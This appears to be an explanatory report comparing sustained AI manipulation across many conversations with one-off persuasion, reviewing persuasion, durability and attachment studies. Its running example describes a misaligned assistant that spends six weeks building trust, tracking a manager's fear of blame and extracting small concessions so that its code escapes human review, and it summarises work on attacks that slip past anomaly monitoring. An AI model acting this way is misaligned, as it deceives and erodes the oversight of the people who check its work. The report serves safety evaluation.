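# Sustained manipulation by AI across many conversations, compared with persuasion in a single one

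## How does steering a person over time differ from persuading them once?

Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe or do. Researchers usually measure this around a single session, meaning one continuous conversation that ends with a break or a new chat. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), most existing studies compare a person's belief just before an intervention with the belief just after it. Sustained manipulation uses several sessions to pursue one aim, and the later sessions build on the earlier ones. It matters to AI safety chiefly because of misaligned models, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Such a model may need people to act for it, for instance by granting a permission or switching off a check.

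Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to write small software changes, and a rule requires a manager to approve each change before it reaches customers. The assistant is misaligned and aims to get the rule relaxed so that its changes reach customers unread.

In a single conversation, a manager asks an AI assistant for a summary of the backlog. The assistant provides it and argues that changes under twenty lines should be exempt from review, because reviewers sent back only three of the last two hundred small changes, each change waited nineteen hours on average, and the exemption would clear most of the queue. This attempt at persuasion requires only her question, the figures and a reasonable argument, and it ends when she agrees or refuses.

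The long version takes six weeks. In the first week, the assistant fixes a report that used to take up the manager's Monday mornings and catches a budget error before the board sees it. In the second, she mentions that her superiors blamed her for an outage last year. The assistant records this, along with its guess that she fears blame more than delay. In week three it asks for something small, that she approve its changes from one daily list instead of one by one. She agrees, and soon she only skims the list. A few days later it asks to leave spelling corrections off the list, and she agrees again. In week four it proposes the exemption for short code changes. She refuses because auditors arrive on Monday. The assistant drops the subject and helps her prepare for the audit, which goes well. In week six it proposes a thirty-day trial of the exemption instead, in which faulty changes are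 reversed automatically and the log shows that she followed written procedure. This addresses her worry about blame, and she signs.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a similar case, in which a model establishes credibility in a safety research team through useful contributions, then frames its requests for wider access as a way to speed up the research. The paper compares this with simpler tactics, such as blackmail with a compromising fact, and points out that an attack spread over many interactions can escape monitoring that looks for single anomalies. A reviewer who read the six weeks of office messages one at a time would probably find nothing to report.

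### What the six weeks require

The long version depends on five things that the single argument can do without.

Steering a person over time most obviously requires **persistent memory**, which is stored information about a user or task that a system carries from one session into later ones. Without it, the assistant in week six would not know that the manager had refused in week four, or why. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists the retention of user-specific information among the features that can make a model more persuasive. However, it describes a model that takes a user's earlier prompts into account because they still fit into the text it can process at once. Six weeks of separate chats require storage that lasts beyond each chat.

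A **user model** is what the system has inferred about a particular person, such as their beliefs, motives, moods and circumstances. Here it is the assistant's guess about blame and delay. Someone who argues a case once also makes guesses about the listener, but may need only reasons that would persuade most managers. The assistant could design the thirty-day trial for this manager only because it had understood why she refused.

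The **relationship** is the trust and familiarity the person has built up with the assistant. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as a "willingness to depend" on another party despite possible bad consequences, and they describe rapport as a sense of close and harmonious connection. Both are states of the person. A model can behave in ways that tend to produce them, but it cannot store or retrieve them, and the person may withdraw them at any time.

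Researchers would use **strategy consistency** to mean keeping to one aim and an adaptable plan across contacts, including after setbacks. The assistant's retreat before the audit is as much a part of the plan as its requests. Dassanayake and colleagues treat strategic planning as a precondition for any attack that takes a long sequence of steps, and they include the ability to pursue a strategy across separate instances of a model that share no stored state. Copies of one model might each arrive at the same aim and pursue it without shared memory, although none of them could then use what the manager let slip in week two.

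The fifth requirement is **repeated access** to the person, if possible at moments the assistant chooses. An assistant that can only reply must wait for the manager to bring up approvals again, but one that can start a conversation may pick the afternoon after a successful audit. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a benchmark for relational manipulation by AI agents, has separate codebook labels for gradual escalation, memory abuse and scheduled follow-up, so a tester can record the misuse of storage and of timing separately from the wording of a message.

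Most of the five need a contribution from the model and another from the software and working arrangements around it.

| Requirement | What the model contributes | What the surrounding system contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Selecting what is worth keeping and using it well later | Storage that outlasts a session, and a way to retrieve it |
| User model | Inference from what the person says and does | Records, messages and calendars to infer from |
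| Relationship | Conduct that earns trust | A stable name and role, so that the person meets "the same" assistant again |
| Strategy consistency | Planning, patience, and adjustment after a refusal | Notes or task files in which a plan can survive |
| Repeated access | A sense of when to speak | Permission to start conversations, and a person who keeps coming back |

User modelling and strategy consistency are therefore mainly abilities of the model, while memory and access are mainly product features that a developer can add or remove without retraining it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI macrosystem" for all the models, other software and humans that a developer deploys together. A claim about steering people over time has to be about such a system, since the same model could run the six-week campaign in one office and be incapable of it in another.

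### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Both versions of the story are persuasion, which covers any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. Whether they are also manipulation depends on how the persuasion works. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish manipulative persuasion from rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where they define manipulation as persuasion that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Deception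 is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. Frightening someone with a true but irrelevant fact would be manipulation without deception.

These definitions identify manipulation by its process and treat harm from the outcome separately. El-Sayed and colleagues show that an acceptable process can have a bad outcome with the case of a person who develops an eating disorder after an AI system persuades them, with good reasons, to eat more healthily. Popular accounts tend to conflate process and outcome. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push a person into a harmful decision. A model that used fear to push someone into a *good* decision fits neither description, but it manipulates by the process definition. For sustained influence, the process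 definition is more useful because a tester can apply it to what the model wrote in week two, before the outcome is known.

The office example also shows a disagreement between the two papers. Suppose every figure in the single argument is true. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the assistant persuaded rationally, whatever its motive. Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, so by their definition the same argument doesn't qualify, because the assistant concealed its goal. The six-week campaign is worse by either definition, since the assistant presented the daily list as a convenience when its purpose was to make the manager stop reading. Even so, much of the campaign consisted of real help and accurate statements. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and they mention a fitness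 coach who cites sound evidence while shaming the client. The coach does both at once, so one can at least examine them together. Over six weeks, the honest and dishonest parts may occur in different sessions, and El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged interaction lets persuasion proceed in small and sometimes unnoticed steps.

Dassanayake and colleagues use "manipulation" more broadly, counting bribes, threats and even rational persuasion among the types open to a misaligned model. That is sensible for a company that wants to protect its approval rule, because a bribe would undo the rule just as well. But a success rate for manipulation in their sense would measure something different from a success rate in the narrower sense.

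### Whose aim it is

A person may use a model to manipulate others, as when a fraudster has it write to his victims. A misaligned model, which Dassanayake and colleagues define as one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, would manipulate people for its own ends. The conversations might look identical, but the five requirements would come from different places. The fraudster supplies the aim, and he can also keep the notes, decide when to write next and start again after a refusal, so the model only has to produce good messages. A misaligned model has no such partner, so it must hold the aim itself and rely on whatever memory and access its deployment offers.

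AI companies currently treat manipulation as a separate risk from misalignment or loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts its threshold for harmful manipulation in the chapter on misuse. The threshold covers a model that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". Misalignment has its own chapter, with a threshold for stealth and awareness of the model's situation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also separates harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, from loss of control, and describes the company's approach to manipulation as still exploratory. An assistant that manipulates one manager for six weeks to escape review belongs partly in both categories, and there is some risk that neither category's team will consider it theirs to test.

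Whether the goal is the model's own also affects how far experimental results generalize. Akbulut and colleagues study models that manipulate participants directly in conversation, not models used as tools for producing propaganda. But the experimenters gave the model its covert goal in written instructions, and King describes the work as simulated misuse. Participants who talked to the model had one chat of at least five exchanges, while a control group read static information cards. Such results can help show how skilled a misaligned model would be at manipulation within a conversation, but they don't show whether it would form such a goal or still pursue it a month later.

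### Why the difference matters for safety claims

A developer needs more than a test score to claim that a model cannot steer a person over time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the particular setting where people will use it. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer writes the case, usually before a major decision such as a release, and a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Within the case, an inability argument claims that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried, or, as Clymer and colleagues put it, could not do so "in any realistic setting". Other arguments accept that the model could cause the harm but claim that safeguards would stop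 it or that it would not try.

An inability argument is weakest at the step from the test to the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example for cyber attacks, in which the broad claim that the system cannot give attackers significant help rests on narrower ones, such as that it scores no higher than a stated baseline on a particular set of tasks. For the office, the broad claim might be that the assistant could not get an employee to relax a safeguard over months of use. Evidence that it barely influenced participants in one half-hour chat would not be enough to support that claim. The same reasoning appears outside formal safety cases. Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities for serious harm, but this reasoning is sound only to the extent that the tests match the harm.

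An AI that rarely persuades someone in one conversation may still succeed over many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single argument wins the manager over one time in twenty. Six independent attempts with the same chance would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Real attempts affect one another, in a direction nobody can predict. Repetition may harden her refusal, or a month of useful work may make her readier to agree than she was in the test. Research on robots gives some support to the second possibility. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) places the most pronounced risk of manipulation in long-term interaction, where personalised influence can accumulate. The campaign in the example also never needed one large change of mind, because it used requests so small that a one-session experiment would have recorded almost no effect from each.

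A model that is persuasive in one conversation also may not be able to steer someone over time. It may argue very well for twenty minutes but forget the manager by the next morning, contradict what it told her last week, or drop its aim once she has said no. Dassanayake and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that understands other minds well but plans poorly might still manipulate people in short interactions. More time also helps the target. In one conversation the manager has only her own judgement to rely on, but over six weeks she can check the figures, ask a colleague what he makes of the daily list, and notice that the assistant keeps returning to the same rule.

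## How persuasive are current models in one conversation?

Researchers have most often studied encounters like the half-hour in which the manager hears one argument and makes up her mind. They measure a single-conversation effect, which is the change in belief or behaviour right after one session, compared with a control group. Three projects with a total of about 94,000 participants show that this effect is substantial for opinions and extends to decisions about small sums of money.

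### What makes a conversation persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Chats could last two to ten turns. Participants earned their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

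Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the same models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 per cent). These ratios imply that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points and the conversation by about ten, so the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

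The researchers also varied how the models argued by giving them one of eight instructions at random. Some instructions were to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views at length before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views first both did worse than that simple instruction.

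Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few instructions the plausible range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The number of claims also accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all their experimental conditions. They conclude that current models persuade mainly through dense information. Because they assigned the instructions at random, these results are better evidence than an ordinary correlation, but they are not conclusive, since an instruction to supply facts may also change a message's tone and structure.

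When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what made the models persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to make information up became no more persuasive. However, the inaccuracy blurs the line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A conversation full of facts looks like an appeal to reason, yet nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model and method, which moved opinions by 15.9 points. Whether those inaccurate claims count as misrepresentation or ordinary error depends on what one thinks the model was doing when it produced them.

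Persuasion at this level does not require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would change a listener's mind most, and let it choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Information about the individual participant added less than one point.

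### Models against expert persuaders

Points on a scale are hard to judge without a human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the political experiments, participants typed with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether the partner was human or AI. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They also included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The researchers offered the experts prizes of up to £1,000. They also let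 the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI average. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

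For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but they improved by one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

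The coached debaters had written 54-word replies in about 95 seconds each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as much weaker and felt they had learned much less, while their sense of being understood declined only about half as much. This supports the information account more firmly than the earlier correlation does, because the researchers changed the AI's rate of output directly.

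It is less clear why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one reason that matters to a particular listener. The length of the list may also suggest a strong case. If the manager is reacting to the length, checking the claims might undo the effect, but if the assistant has given the one reason she cares about, checking would help only if that reason is false. In the experiment, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, so she probably would not notice errors unaided.

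### From opinions to actions

Agreement is only useful to a misaligned model if people act on it, so the last of the four experiments used money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap of 14.7 pence is more reliable than the ratio, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points compared with the canvassers, and its larger advantage was in how much donors gave, so the result is weak evidence that it could get people to do something they had decided against.

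Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, report an increase of 19.7 percentage points in the share of people who signed a real petition. Supplying information changed attitudes, as in earlier work, but the experiments found no evidence that it drove actions, which is a problem for the information account. Eight strategies designed to prompt action were all better at doing so than the strategy that changed attitudes most. In the Save the Children experiment, the designers took this into account and told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. A model's score on opinion change may therefore be a poor guide to whether it could get people to sign a petition, and a developer who tests only opinions could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

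### When the instructions call for manipulation

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly told models to persuade by legitimate-looking means. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also told a model to manipulate. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The model had a covert goal, such as steering the participant towards the riskier of two investment funds. Under "explicit steering", the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it just the goal and an instruction not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The control group's information cards favoured the same side as the model.

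Afterwards, participants could commit what they believed was real money by donating to a campaign group, investing a bonus in the strategy they had chosen, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers only people whose first opinion ran against the model's goal.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
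|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Public policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model was most effective in finance, where it changed both choices and spending. In public policy it changed opinions, but the small difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only explicit steering got more participants to change sides than the cards did, and neither version affected spending. The model's safety training may have contributed to the health results, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. King concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The results are therefore hard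 to extrapolate to an office, which resembles none of the three.

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. These figures are approximate because the judging model, though it did well on clear cases, agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on a set weighted towards difficult ones. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable than either figure.

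More than tripling the number of manipulative responses made almost no difference to how many people changed sides on policy. Individual manipulative cues were not consistently related to success either. Beliefs tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue reliably predicted whether people acted. Some of this may reflect how receptive the participants were, because a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. But in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in many cases from a version with a hidden incentive. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulative language did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

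These two results mean that a company could not estimate an assistant's influence over its staff by counting threats and guilt trips in the chat log. The assistant in the office example would have scored close to zero on that count. By the process definition, manipulative language still wrongs the person whether or not it works.

### What carries over to influence over weeks

Some of this ability would be useful in a long campaign. Even at human speed, the AI was as persuasive as debaters who had prepared and practised for many hours. An assistant limited to short, widely spaced messages would still argue very well.

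The AI's extra advantage from speed and volume matters less over six weeks. In a live chat, a person who disagrees with the AI has about a minute and a half to think of a counter-argument and type it. In the office, a colleague who wants to keep the approval rule has until Friday to write a memo of any length, and the manager has time to read both the memo and the AI's case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given their participants less opportunity to question the claims. That explanation would predict that the persuasive effect fades faster, but their follow-up months later did not show this.

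The experiments tested almost none of the other things the campaign required. The partners were strangers, so the AI had no past favours to draw on and no reputation to protect, and it did not have to remember what someone had told it the week before. Most importantly, no experiment sent a persuader back to a person who had refused, whereas the successful proposal in the office example built on an earlier refusal. When a participant was unconvinced, the session ended and the researchers recorded a small or negative effect.

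Relationships could increase or reduce AI's persuasive advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to someone the listener already trusts. A manager might believe her AI assistant after a month of good work, but a colleague who disagrees with it may have had her trust for ten years.

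### Would one good conversation be enough?

A sceptic could reply that a model this persuasive doesn't need many conversations to manipulate someone. If nearly half of a policy's opponents switch sides within 15 minutes, a misaligned model could persuade someone to approve a request in a single conversation. Most of the change in opinion fades within months, but that wouldn't matter because granting a permission takes seconds. A model that talks to hundreds of employees might also need only one of them to agree.

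This argument is probably right for some requests. An engineer may approve a routine-looking request for access after two sentences, because approving it is quick, he loses nothing by it, and nobody else has to consent. The petition and donation results suggest that models can already get more people to take roughly this kind of action, and some such actions would require hardly any persuasion.

The approval rule is a harder case. Participants in these experiments risked a pound or a few dollars at most, and nobody would hold them responsible for their choice. The manager would have to defend hers to the auditors and to superiors who have blamed her before. She can also look things up, whereas DeepMind's policy participants could not leave the browser window, because the researchers didn't want them to discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. Her decision also has to last, because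 an exemption that she grants on Tuesday and withdraws on Thursday, after talking to a colleague, is of little use to the assistant.

The 48 per cent figure counts people who moved from opposing a position to supporting it. Since the AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, many of them probably began near the middle. In the DeepMind studies, the AI had less effect on what people did with their money than on their opinions. Explicit steering raised the share of people who switched funds by about 30 percentage points, but raised the share who invested their bonus by only about 10.

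Attention is another obstacle. Both Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through the long, dense conversations that worked best. A busy manager may stop reading after the second paragraph, and an assistant that relies on 37 factual claims then loses most of its advantage. The six-week campaign required much less of her attention, and its daily list worked only because she stopped reading it carefully. None of these experiments tested whether people would set aside a duty to an employer, so nobody can yet estimate how often one conversation would be enough to make them do so.

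## Do the effects of a conversation last, and do repeated conversations add up?

If one conversation doesn't win the manager over, the assistant can try again. How much it gains depends on how much of a conversation's effect remains later (durability) and how much further conversations add to it (accumulation). In several experiments that measured durability, most of the change in political opinions faded. There is very little evidence on accumulation.

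### How long one conversation's effect lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had discussed political issues with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same issues again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. However, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain why the AI's effect remained larger.

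The one-month and ten-month results do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 40 per cent of an effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.13 after five months and to almost nothing after ten. The 1.9 points that remained could plausibly be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.3, but even 0.4 is more than constant decay would leave. Most of the change seems to fade within weeks, while a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and mostly different issues.

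In the same follow-up, the people who had been asked to donate to Save the Children received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the chat and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The six-week campaign relied on each small agreement making the next one easier, but here a successful request did not make people measurably more ready to agree to the same request again. However, nobody argued for the donation the second time, and months had passed without any contact, whereas the manager gets the assistant's next request within days, from a system she uses all the time.

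Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in political opinions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was still present two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) also found an immediate drop, of about 9 to 12 points. The drop was about as large when the model only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments as when it was told to persuade, and clearly smaller when it had to persuade without evidence.

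This dependence on evidence might also explain why the change lasted. Someone who learns that a photograph is fake has little reason to believe in it again, whereas a person who changes their mind about housing policy will soon hear arguments for their old view. If that is right, the manager may still believe the assistant's figures about small changes long after a colleague has talked her out of the conclusion that review is unnecessary. The assistant could then build on those figures in a later conversation.

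A week is probably the most useful interval to study for an assistant that someone uses at work. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), measured attitudes to free trade and legal kidney markets immediately after a chat with GPT-3.5 and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later. Most of the changes lasted at least a week. Someone who talks to an assistant every few days may therefore start each conversation still influenced by much of the last one's effect.

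### Four weekly conversations on one topic

The Talk2AI project comes closest to testing whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Italian adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which cover 770 people and 3,080 conversations. The researchers assigned each person one model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or a Mistral model) and one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation), and kept both the same for all four weeks. Each session lasted ten turns and began with the participant writing at least 50 words about the topic.

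After every session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating to a relevant charity.

A companion analysis, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), followed these answers from week to week. Conviction barely changed, since people who began highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less so, and most changes were to a neighbouring band on the scale. Yet many of the same people reported that the conversations had changed their opinion, often with ratings between 60 and 90.

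If those reports measured lasting change, people should have been far from where they began after four in a row, and their conviction should have fallen. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues therefore treat the reports as a sense of having been influenced, which can occur without a lasting change of belief. This reading also weakens the claim in their title, since the "susceptible" people were those who said that the model had influenced them. Testers therefore can't measure total change by asking people after each session how far they moved and adding up the answers.

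The conviction ratings could also have stayed stable while some participants changed their minds, because participants wrote a new opening statement each week and the question referred to "your initial arguments". A person who changed her mind in week two could have written a different opening in week three and truthfully reported that she was convinced of it.

Several features of the design make Talk2AI a poor guide to sustained manipulation:

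- The models had no position to argue for. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, to keep replies to about 100 words and to prevent any change of subject.
- Participants saw prompts that encouraged them to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure.
- Neither paper describes any memory carried from one session to the next.
- Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions. Those who found the conversations annoying were presumably more likely to leave.
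- Everyone who remained had the same number of conversations, so the researchers could not compare four sessions with one.

Talk2AI tested repeated exposure to a critical conversation partner, which is a much weaker treatment than repeated persuasion. Still, a model that criticises someone's arguments every week consistently pushes them towards less confidence in those arguments. If the effects of such criticism accumulated strongly, conviction should have declined somewhat even with this weaker treatment.

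### What repetition could add

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any model can do.

Suppose each conversation moves a person *e* points towards the assistant's position, and a share *r* of the total movement remains when the next conversation begins. The total is *e* after one conversation, *e* + *re* after two, and *e* + *re* + *r*²*e* after three. Because the contributions of older conversations keep shrinking, the total levels off at *e*/(1 − *r*).

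Let *e* be 10 points, close to the average effect in the Levers experiments, and let *r* be 0.4 a month, as in their follow-up. With monthly conversations, the total goes from 10 to 14 to 15.6 and levels off near 17, then falls to about 7 before each new conversation. A monthly campaign would therefore achieve only about two thirds more than a single conversation, and only if the assistant made its request right after a conversation.

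Weekly conversations change the result considerably, because at the same monthly rate of decay about 80 per cent of the effect remains after a week, counting four weeks to a month. The total effect reaches 36 points after six conversations and levels off near 49. Someone who began opposed to the position, at 30 on a 100-point scale, would end up at 79.

All of this assumes that the sixth conversation is as persuasive as the first. The next table keeps the weekly decay and the 10-point effect of the first conversation, and changes only how much the later conversations add.

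| What each later conversation adds | Total after six weekly conversations | Where the total ends up |
|---|---|---|
| The full 10 points | 36 | Levels off near 49 |
| One seventh of the distance still left to 100, for a person who began at 30 | 28 | Levels off near 31 |
| Half as much as the conversation before | 8 | Peaks at 13, then returns to 0 |

In the last case, the person is less persuaded after six weeks than after the first conversation. The effect of a single conversation fades at the same rate in all three rows, so a developer who knew that rate exactly still could not tell which row applied.

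### Would later conversations work as well as the first?

No published trial appears to have had a model argue for the same position to the same people several times and measured what each session added. The political experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues come close. Participants had about four conversations each on average, but within a study each one was on a different issue. The researchers list whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects as a question for future work. Shen and colleagues include adaptation to a person over time in their taxonomy of manipulation, but their experiment consisted of one conversation of five to ten exchanges.

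The indirect evidence mostly suggests diminishing returns. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. A person who moves towards the position joins the group on whom the model has less effect, partly because they have less of the scale left to move along. This resembles the second row of the table. However, the two figures come from different people, and someone the model has just persuaded may not respond like someone who agreed all along.

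A second reason to expect diminishing returns is that persuasion depends heavily on information. Across the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims. The AI's usual 37 or so claims moved opinions 4.2 points further than the 12 made by the slowed-down version. If a second conversation added 37 new claims to the first 37, the same relationship would predict a further shift of less than three points, compared with an initial effect of about 14. This calculation is crude, because it treats two conversations as one long one and ignores everything the person does in between. It may also overestimate the gain, because it assumes that the model has another 37 relevant claims to offer, and a model without memory would probably repeat many of the old ones.

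But an assistant that remembers the first conversation could do more than add claims. In the office example, it learned from the manager's refusal which objection to answer. The first conversation may have made the later one succeed without persuading her of anything. Trust that builds up over weeks could have a similar effect. The formula leaves out both possibilities, since a refusal counts as zero points and the next conversation starts from there.

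This calculation may also underestimate accumulation because it assumes that every effect fades completely, whereas the ten-month follow-up suggests that some of the change lasts. Suppose that a seventh of each conversation's effect never faded, and that 40 per cent still remained after one month. A year of monthly conversations would then produce about 29 points instead of 17, and the total would keep rising until the person's view could shift no further. Nobody knows whether the effect that remains at ten months is permanent, or whether a second conversation on the same issue would leave an equally large one.

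Even a correct version of the formula would describe only opinions, but the office campaign depended more on concessions. An arrangement such as the daily list stays in force after the manager has forgotten the reasons for it, and it gives the assistant a new starting point. Her opinion therefore has to be favourable only at the moment she agrees. The donation follow-up didn't test this, because its participants had to make a new decision, whereas a standing arrangement continues until somebody ends it. However, the manager's concessions are easier to detect than a gradual change in her opinions, because an auditor can look up January's approval procedure and ask who changed it.

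## Do people come to trust and depend on a model over weeks of use?

A person's opinions may return to what they were between conversations while their relationship with the assistant grows stronger. In the office example, the manager accepted the daily list after the assistant had done two weeks of useful work, and it barely had to argue for the list. Trials lasting three or four weeks suggest that people can become attached to a model they talk to most days, though the average effects are modest. There is much less evidence on whether people who are attached to a model follow its requests.

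### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

The most informative trials come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and are reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions about a month later. 91 per cent of those who began the daily conversations were still taking part at the end.

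The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed an interest in the person's life. A relationship-avoiding version was formal and distant.

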